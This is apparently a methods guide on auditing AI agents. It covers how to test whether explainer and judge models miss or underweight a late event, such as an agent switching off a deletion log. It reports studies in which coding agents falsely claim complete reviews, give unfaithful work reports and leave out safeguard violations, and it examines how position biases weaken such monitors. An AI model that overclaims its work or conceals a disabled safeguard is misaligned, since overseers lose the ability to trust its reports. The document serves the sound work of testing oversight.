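If the whole record is in the explainer's prompt, the tester only has to confirm that the prompt wasn't cut short. Many explainers instead open the record with tools, and the log shows what each tool call returned. The tester should search those results for a phrase that occurs only at step 53. A command that names the right file doesn't show that the explainer saw that step, because the tool may have returned only part of the file.

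Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes how a long file can be cut short in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If the whole file exceeds a token limit, the Read tool returns only the first page, with a notice of how much the model has received and how to get the rest. An explainer that ignores the notice will write from the first page alone, and its coverage curve will look like severe lead bias.

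Some agents stop at the first page. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined session logs from software that passes tool results to coding agents, and found no case of an agent requesting the second part of an overlong result. This did not hold in two other collections of logs.

The same researchers also gave five models lists of up to 50 files and asked which one contained the code relevant to a bug. Sorting the lists by keyword put the right file first about 70% of the time instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than three percentage points, and the changes went in both directions. These models needed the right file to be on the list, but its position made little difference. However, a list of file names is much easier to take in than a long transcript.

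Models often fail to reach the evidence in other tasks too. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorts the wrong answers of six search agents by whether the agent had ever retrieved the key documents. For five of the six, most errors came from not retrieving them.

### OverclaimBench: what agents read and what they claim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how much agents read before they wrote a review. Its test, OverclaimBench, resembles an audit in which a set of files is the record, the agent is the explainer, and the agent's one-page brief is the audit explanation.

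The five scenarios were a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure (100), a release check on payments software (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519). Each contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response somebody had disabled. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review. Each proprietary model's context window was large enough to hold all the files in any one scenario.

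Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues used transcripts from the main agent and any subagents (helper agents it started) to measure what had been read. A file counted as touched if a tool result contained at least one line found in no other file. A defect counted as read only if every line needed to recognise it had appeared. A model judge then compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of untouched files.

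Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They gave a misleading account in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not disclosing the gap in 27.5%. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened a single proof and wrote that it had read all 240 in full.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claim probably didn't cause the difference, because agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%. What the agents had read mattered far more, as they reported 83.2% of the defects they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. These rates and the total number of misses imply that agents had not fully read about four fifths of the defects they missed.

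A second experiment supports this. Across 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring the agent to use subagents, rather than forbidding their use, raised the average share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Each subagent also had less text to review, which may itself have helped. However, among reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

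OverclaimBench does not test the effect of position. Each defect stayed in the same place in every run, and the agents chose which files to open and in what order. One could use the transcripts to compare defects that an agent read early with those it read late, but this could confuse position with importance, because agents may open the files they consider most important first.

### Asking about the event

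When the log shows that the explainer did read step 53, the tester can ask the explainer about that step. The tester should ask in a copy of the session with the tools turned off, so that the explainer can't look up the answer.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned agents that had repaired software and reported on their own work. They stopped each of 37 jobs at four points, copied the session and asked factual questions about what had happened. The agents answered 93.6% of the 4,799 questions correctly. A fresh model scored 92.7% when it read the full record, but 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Most of what the reports failed to convey was therefore still available to the agent.

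The reports mentioned many of these facts, but without enough detail to answer the question. Two annotators examined a sample and attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to such facts. One report referred to a test with a fake database program, but left out that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding the evidence raised scores by about 19 points, but adding only a bare mention of such facts did not help the reader. A tester should therefore check for vague mentions before treating an event as missing.

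The study did not vary position. At the last stopping point, about 85% of the unrecovered facts came from earlier phases of the job. Three of the four phases were earlier ones, so this does not suggest a bias against early facts.

A correct answer shows that the explainer can find the event when a question points to it, but not that it noticed the event while writing the explanation. The question's wording can also give the answer away, so "What happened to the deletion log?" is better than "Did the agent switch off the deletion log?"

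The tester should put the same question to a matching record without the event. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge that saw only the reply seemed to catch between 34% and 76% of the flaws it could not see, depending on the type of flaw, but it flagged flawless runs at the same rate. If an explainer reports a problem with the log in 90% of records that contain one and 30% of records that don't, only the 60-point difference is evidence that it detected the event.

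A wrong answer may mean the text is no longer in the explainer's context. In long sessions, many agents replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what will be needed later in the session, so the model can drop a detail before its importance becomes clear.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of these constraints. The summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what not to do as they were to drop descriptions of what to build.

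Compaction could indirectly cause an explanation to leave out a late event. The event may be recent enough to survive while the summary drops the rule it broke. Suppose the company said at step 1 not to change any database settings. An explainer that has lost this instruction may treat the change at step 53 as routine maintenance, so the tester should ask about the rule as well as the event.

### Showing the segment alone

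Next the tester gives the explainer only steps 52 to 55 and any rule they break, and asks for the usual explanation. If the event is still missing, its position in the full record can't be the main reason for the omission.

Smyth and colleagues used a similar procedure to validate their planted defects. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report the defect, and had to report nothing once the researchers repaired it. When a defect depended on several files, the model also had to report nothing if any of them was missing. The same three conditions would suit an audit. Without them, the tester can't tell whether the explainer recognised the event or just tends to report problems in short extracts.

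Some failures persist even when the model sees an item on its own. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it approved the proof in some runs and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. In those same runs, it claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page, though they have not established this. An explainer could similarly describe a large deletion as a normal one, with the log left on, when the log had been turned off.

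If the explainer does report the event in isolation, the tester should ask how serious it is. An explainer that calls the event minor probably left it out of the full explanation for that reason. The tester can also check this by raising the word limit, because minor findings should then start to appear.

If the explainer reports step 53 when given only the extract, that still doesn't prove position bias. The extract is shorter than the full record and contains fewer competing events, and either difference could explain the result.

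### Moving the event and repeating the run

The last check is the experiment from the worked example. If the explainer misses the event equally often at every position, the cause is more likely the length of the record or competition from other material than the event's position.

If coverage does change with position, the tool log can show whether the explainer didn't open the late event or opened it but didn't report it. Suppose the explainer opened the event in 196 of the 200 runs that had it at step 10, but in only 174 of the 200 that had it at step 53, and reported it in 184 and 164 runs. At both positions, it reported the event in 94% of the runs where it opened it, so the whole gap comes from opening the late event less often. If it had opened the event in 196 runs at each position and the report counts were the same, it would have reported 94% of the early events it opened but only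 84% of the late ones, and the gap would have arisen after reading.

An explainer may be more careful in the runs where it reads to the end, which would make the figure for late events look too good. The tester can avoid this by putting the entire record in the prompt and repeating the comparison.

An explainer that relies on the agent's plan can also seem to have a lead bias, because plans usually come early. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, actions and final reports in real coding sessions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the actions. The comparison is coarse, because it reduces all three to sequences of six action types and a typical report made only four claims. The agents were also describing their own work, so a separate explainer may behave differently.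 A tester can check for this reliance by removing the plan and leaving the event where it is. If coverage of the event rises, the plan was distracting the explainer.

### When the explanation contradicts the record

A false statement is easier to find than an omission because the explanation contains something to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines false statements in real conversations between developers and agents. The researchers started from 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reports and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. The records were clear enough to classify 339 of them.

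In 69% of these, the agent overstated what it had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to a different branch from the one the user's request tracked. Another 13% misreported an observation, such as a count or the result of a check. About 12% gave an unsupported technical explanation, and 8% credited real work or evidence to the wrong thing. In one of these, an agent called its new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of an older version. (Some claims fell into more than one category.)

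These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably underrepresent subtler errors. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37%.

They also built a detector, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra instructions based on their categories. It received each report along with the record of the work that preceded it. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Specific instructions clearly help, though this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

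The method does not cover omissions. Users can challenge only the claims they see, and FaithDetector would pass an explanation that left out step 53. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

A tester can get around this by requiring every explanation to state whether the agent disabled any safeguard. An explainer that would otherwise omit step 53 must then either report it or write something the record contradicts. If it denies the event in the explanation but describes it correctly in the copied session, withholding is a serious possibility. Carelessness can also produce false assurances, as in the proof reviews, so the tester should repeat the run before concluding anything about intent.

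### From the pattern to the likely cause

Each pattern in the table refers to rates over repeated runs.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Position bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The event is not in the tool results, and reading stopped at a page or length limit | Unread because of the tool | Position caused the omission, but the repair is to the reading process |
| The event is not in the tool results, and the explainer skipped other parts too | Unread because the review was incomplete | Only if moving the event changes how often the explainer opens it |
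| The explainer read the event but can't answer questions about it after compaction | Dropped from the context | Only if moving the event changes how often it survives |
| The explainer reads the event at every position but reports it less often when it is late | Dropped or given too little weight because of its position | Yes |
| The explainer reports the event in isolation but misses it equally often at every position in the full record | Crowded out by length or other events | No |
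| The explainer omits the event even in isolation, or calls it minor | Not recognised, or thought unimportant | No |
| The explainer describes the event correctly and calls it serious when asked, but omits or denies it at every position | Possibly withheld | No |
| The explanation mentions the event only in vague terms | Too little detail | Only if clear reports are rarer at some positions |

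## Measuring how a judge weighs early and late findings

When the explainer does report that the agent switched off the deletion log, the judge still has to give that finding enough weight. The tester checks whether sentence order affects that weight by reordering many explanations in the same way as in the database example.

### The paired test

The tester makes two versions of an explanation that differ only in where one finding appears. The judge reads each version in a separate session with the same instructions, and the tester compares the two verdicts or scores. Because both versions describe the same case, differences between cases, such as how serious the finding is, cannot cause the verdicts or scores to differ.

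The sentences usually need rewriting before they can be moved. For example, "It switched off the deletion log to complete a large deletion" makes no sense at the start of a text, because "it" refers to nothing. The tester should rewrite every sentence so that it makes sense in any position, as in "At step 53 the agent switched off the deletion log to complete a large deletion", and use the rewritten sentences in both versions. The step numbers keep the chronology clear, so moving a sentence changes only the order of presentation.

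Moving a finding from third place to first also pushes back the two sentences before it, so swapping it with a neutral sentence of similar length disturbs the text less. The tester can then swap two neutral sentences and check that this changes no more verdicts than having the judge reread the unchanged text. Longer explanations also need a test with the finding in the middle.

A judge might also become stricter for a reason unrelated to the finding, such as an abrupt opening. To check for this, the tester makes a second set of pairs in which a harmless sentence replaces the finding, such as "At step 53 the agent left the deletion log on during a large deletion". If moving this sentence to the front also makes the judge fail more agents, that part of the effect is unrelated to misconduct.

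### Two hundred invented pairs

Suppose a tester has 200 explanations of 200 different records, each with one finding that should make the agent fail. The judge misses the finding if it passes the agent anyway.

| | Judge catches it in the late version | Judge misses it in the late version |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge catches it in the early version** | 148 | 24 |
| **Judge misses it in the early version** | 8 | 20 |

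The judge misses 44 of the late findings (22%) and 28 of the early ones (14%), a gap of 8 percentage points. It reaches the same verdict on both versions in 168 pairs, so the evidence about which position is worse comes from the other 32. In 24 of those, it misses the finding only when it appears late, and in 8 only when it appears early.

If position had no effect on average, each of the 32 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction, is

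p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,8)] / 2³² ≈ 0.007

where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 32. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the judge very probably does worse on late findings, but the tester can't yet tell whether the problem is slight or serious.

A judge whose verdicts vary at random will also produce flips, but in roughly equal numbers in each direction. This noise can hide a position effect but will seldom create the appearance of one. The tester should therefore compare the 24 flips in one direction with the 8 in the other, rather than attribute all 32 to position.

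The noise floor can also help show whether an average gap of zero hides position effects that cancel out. Suppose that in 16 pairs the judge misses the finding only when it appears late, and in another 16 only when it appears early. If the judge also changes about 32 verdicts when it rereads 200 identical texts, noise can explain all 32 differences. If it changes only 6, position is affecting many verdicts, but in different directions for different explanations.

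### Measuring weight with scores and probabilities

A judge can give a late finding less weight and still fail the agent. Comparing verdicts will not reveal this, but comparing scores can. With a scale from 1 to 10, the tester subtracts one score from the other in each pair and averages the differences. A difference of half a point will matter mainly for agents near the pass mark.

If the judge can state a probability, the tester can measure the weight of a finding more exactly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, studied how models revise their belief in a biological hypothesis as they read experimental results. They define the weight of a result as the change it makes in the log odds:

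w = logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

They report it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the new odds and the old.

Suppose a judge puts the probability of misconduct at 20% when the explanation leaves a finding out, 60% when the finding comes first and 40% when it comes last. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5 with the finding first and to 0.67 with it last, so the finding weighs 7.8 decibans in first place and 4.3 in last place. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% weighs about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%. This makes the scale useful for explanations that already look damning, where a finding can't raise the probability by many points.

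### One changed sentence in two similar documents

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) report a large experiment on position within a text. They gave a judge two documents that were identical except for one sentence, and asked it to score how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how much the changed sentence affected the score, whereas most tests of long texts measure whether a model can find a planted sentence.

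They altered the sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another of the same kind. They then put zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, which gave 100 positions in documents of 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came from either the same Wikipedia article or an unrelated one.

The seven judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude 5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. The factorial design tests all 4,200 combinations of the conditions (7 × 3 × 2 × 100), with at least 100 documents for each. It can show whether the effect of position depends on the model, the kind of change or the context.

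The researchers measure early-position bias as the mean similarity score when the change is in the second half of the document minus the mean when it is in the first half. A positive figure means that the judge penalizes early changes more. For example, if a judge gives an average score of 84 when the "not" comes late and 78 when it comes early, the bias is 6 points.

With the original context, the bias was at most about one point for five of the seven models. It reached 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4, both for inserted negations. Aksoy and colleagues also tested whether the scores for the two halves had the same distribution, and found a significant difference in 31 of 42 combinations of model, change and context. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most of the exceptions. But with so many documents, a test can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the bias is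 more informative.

Averaging over halves also hides the extremes. The researchers compared scores for the same negations in mirrored positions, using the Wasserstein distance described earlier for coverage curves. The distance between score distributions was as high as 16.5 points for GPT-4o but always below 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-4o and Gemma showed the bias even in documents of five sentences or fewer, so keeping an audit explanation short doesn't prevent it. The bias also depended heavily on the scoring instructions, which described four bands of the scale. When the researchers removed the bands, Gemma's bias for negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. They don't establish why, but judges may favour scores at the edges of bands, as GPT-4o did, and a slight bias could then move a score from one edge to the next. An audit rubric that describes each level of a scale might have the same effect,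 so the tester should test with the audit's actual rubric.

The bias also depended on context. When the surrounding text was unrelated, the negation bias shrank for GPT-4o and Gemma, and GPT-4o's bias for the other two kinds of change reversed. Claude, which had no bias in the original context, developed a 0.9-point bias for negations. Unrelated text also made judges more lenient in 19 of 21 combinations of model and change. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that an altered sentence can contradict its neighbours only when they are on the same topic.

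Similarly, moving a finding within an explanation could weaken it by separating it from a related sentence. The sentence about the deletion log is more damaging next to one reporting that the database requires every deletion to be logged, so it is safer for the tester to move both together.

Length had a large effect of its own. When one sentence was negated in documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. So even a judge with no position bias might give one serious sentence very little weight in a long explanation.

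The experiment is not quite a paired test because the text surrounding a sentence changed along with its position. Early sentences were followed by text from later in the article, and late ones were preceded by text from earlier in it. Averaging over many documents reduces this problem but may not remove it. Rating similarity also differs from deciding whether an agent misbehaved. The results are good evidence that judges can weigh identical changes differently depending on their position, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an audit.

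### Irrelevant statements before and after an argument

A second experiment is closer to an audit because the judges gave verdicts. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer questions and then asked other models whether the answers were correct. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. This reasoning resembles an explanation in that its author is arguing for a conclusion.

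Showing judges the reasoning changed many of their verdicts. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table gives the share of its answers that each of several judges passed.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

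Seeing the reasoning made the weak judge much more credulous, while DeepSeek and Claude used it to spot mistakes. But better-written reasoning also misled the stronger judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, 46.4% of which were right, the reasoning raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude's from 48.8% to 69.8%. A judge that reads only a fluent explanation could be similarly easy to persuade.

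Tu and colleagues then added four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They put all four either before the reasoning or after it. Ideally, the statements would not affect the verdict in either place.

| Judge | No added statements | Statements first | Statements last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
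| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 30 points when the statements came first and by 9 when they came last. All six judges passed fewer answers with the statements first, even when the researchers made one or all of the statements false. The difference was tiny for DeepSeek, which passed almost nothing in either case. Qwen3-32B passed slightly more answers than usual when the statements came last.

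The researchers compare this to the way people read. An error at the start of an argument casts doubt on everything after it, while an error at the end leaves the earlier steps intact. Here no step relied on the Earth's orbit, so an early error about it was no reason to doubt the later steps. The judges may also have reacted to the strange opening. A text that starts with unrelated facts seems to belong to a different question, but a relevant finding at the start of an audit explanation would not create that impression. The 21-point difference for GPT-4o is therefore a poor estimate of the bias to expect in an audit.

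The form of the verdict could also have enlarged the effect. The judges could reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so mild doubt counted as a failure. They gave this verdict without reasoning first. A judge that writes out its reasons might notice that the added statements are irrelevant and disregard them, or its reasons might carry the same bias. A tester should have the judge reason exactly as much as it does in the real audit.

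### Same facts, opposite biases

Other experiments find extra weight on late text. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in 1946 that people form a better impression of someone when a list of traits begins with the good ones. Hämäläinen ran a paired test with 200 pairs of descriptions of job candidates. Both descriptions in a pair had the same three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, but one began with the favourable adjectives and the other with the unfavourable ones.

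When the models rated each description separately from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave both the same score in 67.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 77.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in only 39.5%. When the scores differed, all three models usually preferred the description that ended with the good traits:

| Model | Higher score when good traits come last | Higher score when good traits come first |
|---|---|---|
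| GPT-4o | 23% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 1.5% |

For GPT-4o that is 46 pairs against 19, a split that would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such experiments. But the model gave more weight to early text in the experiments with changed sentences and irrelevant statements. Within Hämäläinen's study, the direction also reversed when GPT-4o had to choose between the two candidates in a single prompt. It picked the one whose good traits came first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%.

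Igoe and colleagues also report that the order of the evidence affected how newer models (Qwen3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) revised their beliefs. Each piece of evidence was a short laboratory result, and the model had to combine them all into one probability, much as an audit judge combines several findings into a verdict. GPT-4o's bias changed direction with the task, so a correction for lead bias that helps with one kind of judgment could harm another.

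### Errors that a model has to find for itself

Position can matter differently when the model must first notice the problem. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list the faulty sentences in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, with planted errors that included impossible dates, misused terms and contradictory figures. It then compared how well the models found errors at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the documents.

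Seven of the nine models in this comparison scored highest at the end. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 13.0% at the beginning, 9.2% in the middle and 16.8% at the end. Some of these leads were negligible: Fin-R1, a specialized model, scored a hundredth of a point higher at the end than at the beginning. Qwen3-14B scored highest at the beginning, with 22.7% against 20.6% at the end, and GPT-3.5 scored highest in the middle.

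He et al. attribute the pattern to primacy and recency, and suggest that the end stands out because it is closest to where the model starts writing its answer. However, each position contained different errors, so the results can't separate the effect of position from how hard the errors were to spot. The end of a tender notice, for instance, might have more deadlines and contact details, where mistakes are easier to see.

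A study of computer code found almost the opposite. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) inserted simple one-line faults, such as a loop that runs one step too far, into 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. They placed the faults at random within each quarter of the program. Of the faults the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter and only 6% in the last.

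These figures are shares of the successes, so they would also depend on how many faults each quarter contained. But the success rates were also lowest in the last quarter for every type of fault. Haroon and colleagues suggest that models lose context or attend less to code further from the start. The answer format may also be a cause, because unless the code came with line numbers, a model had to count lines and would be more likely to miscount towards the end.

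The researchers also rearranged the functions in the Java programs without changing what the programs did. This reduced the models' accuracy by 83% on faults they had located before. Some of this drop would have occurred without any rearrangement, because the researchers retested only faults that a model had just found, and a model that finds a fault by chance won't always find it again.

Both tasks are closer to the explainer's job than to the judge's. A judge reading a four-sentence explanation only has to decide how much the finding matters. A judge that also receives the record has to search for the finding too, and it could favour the end of the record when searching and the beginning of the explanation when deciding. The tester can separate the two effects by asking the judge, after its verdict, to list the problems it saw. If a late finding is missing from the list, the judge either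 missed it or thought it unimportant. The judge gave too little weight to a late finding that it listed but that didn't affect the verdict.

### Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model

Studies of people have produced the same mixture of primacy and recency. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which both can arise from a single process, where a reader starts with a belief and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. According to the review *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), accounting researchers have relied on the model especially to study order effects.

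*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the formula as

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ · (s(eₖ) − R)

Here Cₖ is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after the kth piece of evidence. The term s(eₖ) is how strong that evidence seems on its own, R is the reference point the reader compares it with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment, also from 0 to 1.

In the adding version of the model, R is zero, and evidence ranges from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The weight depends on the current belief, Cₖ₋₁, and equals Cₖ₋₁ for negative evidence and 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for positive evidence. The same negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

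Suppose a judge begins with a belief of 0.5 that the agent behaved acceptably. The backup is positive evidence of strength 0.4, and switching off the log is negative evidence of strength 0.6. If the judge reads about the backup first, its belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.28. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 and then rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.52. With a pass mark of 0.5, the agent passes only if the judge reads about the log first.

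The difference between the two results is 0.24, which is 0.4 × 0.6. With one positive and one negative finding, the difference equals the product of their strengths whatever the starting belief, so order matters more when the findings are stronger. When both findings point the same way, order makes no difference.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supports part of this with an experiment on people. They showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training meant to help them with the task did not eliminate the recency. A human judge who adjusts a rating after each paragraph of an explanation might therefore give too much weight to the last paragraph, and a warning might not be enough to prevent it.

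The model can also produce primacy. In the averaging version, R is the current belief, so the reader moves some fraction of the way towards each new item. If the fraction is always one half, the last of three items gets half the total weight, the middle one a quarter and the first an eighth, with the remaining eighth on the starting belief. But if the reader's attention fades and the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the first item counts most, with a weight of about 33%, compared with 22% for the second and 13% for the third.

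The adding version suits a question about a single claim, such as whether the agent disabled a safeguard, while the averaging version suits an overall estimate, such as a score for how carefully the agent worked. If judges behave as the model predicts, the same explanation could produce different order effects depending on which question the auditor asks.

Among the language-model results, Hämäläinen's ratings look like an average with steady weights, and the extra weight on early text in the other experiments looks like fading attention. The model behind these descriptions can produce either pattern, so it only describes results after the fact and does not predict which pattern a new judge will show. It was also designed for people who take in evidence piece by piece, whereas a language model usually has the full explanation in its prompt before it gives any verdict.

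The tester can check whether step-by-step updating causes a recency effect by running the paired test in two ways. In one, the judge sees the findings one at a time and updates its probability after each. In the other, it gives a single probability at the end. If late findings outweigh early ones only in the first version, the updating procedure is causing the effect.

### When extra weight on early text is reasonable

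Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the order of evidence should not matter. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) explain in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that an ideal reasoner multiplies the odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. Equivalently, each piece adds a weight to the log odds.

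This holds only if the order carries no information. Writers often put the most important things first, as journalists do, and an auditor may ask an explainer to begin with the most serious problem. A judge that sees the deletion log in third place could then reasonably infer that the explainer ranked it as less serious.

Suppose that in past audits an explainer opened with the main finding in 80% of the cases where that finding was serious, but in only 30% of the cases where it was minor. Seeing the finding first should then multiply the odds that it is serious by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and seeing it later should multiply them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. This could justify a judge in giving early findings considerably more weight than late ones when the wording leaves their seriousness unclear. Position should matter much less when the explanation states plainly that the agent broke the company's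 rules by disabling a safeguard, because the judge can assess the seriousness of that for itself.

Some of the bias that Aksoy and colleagues measured may have a similar justification. The first sentence of a passage often introduces its subject, so negating it can change how a reader understands the rest. The effect of Tu and colleagues' irrelevant statements is harder to justify this way, because putting a fact about the Earth's orbit first does not make it more relevant to an unrelated question.

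A tester can find out whether a judge is drawing such conclusions by removing the reason for them. The tester shuffles the findings at random and tells the judge, "These findings are in random order." Position then carries no information about importance, and any remaining advantage for early findings is unjustified. The tester runs the same pairs with and without the note:

| Instruction | Judge misses only the late version | Judge misses only the early version | Gap |
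|---|---|---|---|
| No note about order | 24 of 200 | 8 of 200 | 8 points |
| "These findings are in random order" | 13 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 2 points |

In these invented results, the note reduces the gap by 6 points, which suggests that the judge had mostly been treating order as a sign of importance. But if we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about −1 to 13 points. With 800 pairs and the same proportions, it would be about 2 to 10 points. Testing whether a note changes the gap takes many more pairs than showing that the gap exists.

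The tester should compare the gaps as well as the total number of misses, because any extra instruction could make the judge miss less overall. In the invented data, the number of pairs in which the judge misses exactly one version falls from 32 without the note to 22 with it, and a general improvement could explain part of that drop.

If the gap stays at 8 points, the judge may have a fixed bias, or it may have ignored the note. A third version of the prompt helps distinguish these. The tester arranges the findings from least to most serious and tells the judge so. A judge that uses the note should now give late findings more weight than it did without a note. If the judge does this but still favours early findings when told that the order is random, it can use information about order and also has a position bias.

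A judge may sensibly expect an explanation to put the most serious problem first, but that assumption can mislead it in a particular audit. If the explanation is chronological, the judge will treat a finding about step 53 as minor because it appears near the end, when it appears there only because the step happened late.

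## Controlling other order effects in the judging prompt

In the paired test, the judge reads the early and late versions of an explanation in separate sessions. A tester could instead put both versions in one prompt and ask which describes worse conduct, since small differences may be easier to notice side by side. But one version has to come first, and the judge may favour it for that reason alone. Most judging prompts also list several criteria or possible scores, and the order of the items can change the verdict.

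### Swapping the two explanations

Suppose the tester always puts the early version first. A judge that tends to pick the first candidate will then pick the early version, and it will look as if the early finding had carried more weight. The swap test separates the two effects by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the candidates in opposite orders. Here are invented results for 200 pairs, in which the judge always had to choose one version:

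| The judge's choices in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The early version both times | 50 |
| The late version both times | 20 |
| Whichever version came first | 110 |
| Whichever version came second | 20 |

The judge picks the early version in 160 of 200 pairs (80%) when it comes first, but in only 70 (35%) when it comes second. A tester who ran only the first order would report a very large bias towards early findings. The real evidence for such a bias comes from the pairs where the judge picked the same version in both orders. It chose the early version in 50 of these and the other version in 20, which is still a clear difference but a much smaller effect.

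Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, give two measures for such results. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders, here 70 of 200, or 35%. Preference fairness shows which way the inconsistent pairs lean, from −1 if the judge always picks the first candidate to 1 if it always picks the second. For n pairs, of which p lean to the first candidate and r to the second, their formula simplifies to

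preference fairness = (r − p) / n

In the example, fairness is (20 − 110) / 200, or −0.45. A tester needs both measures, because a judge with 65 inconsistent pairs on each side would have the same consistency but a fairness of 0.

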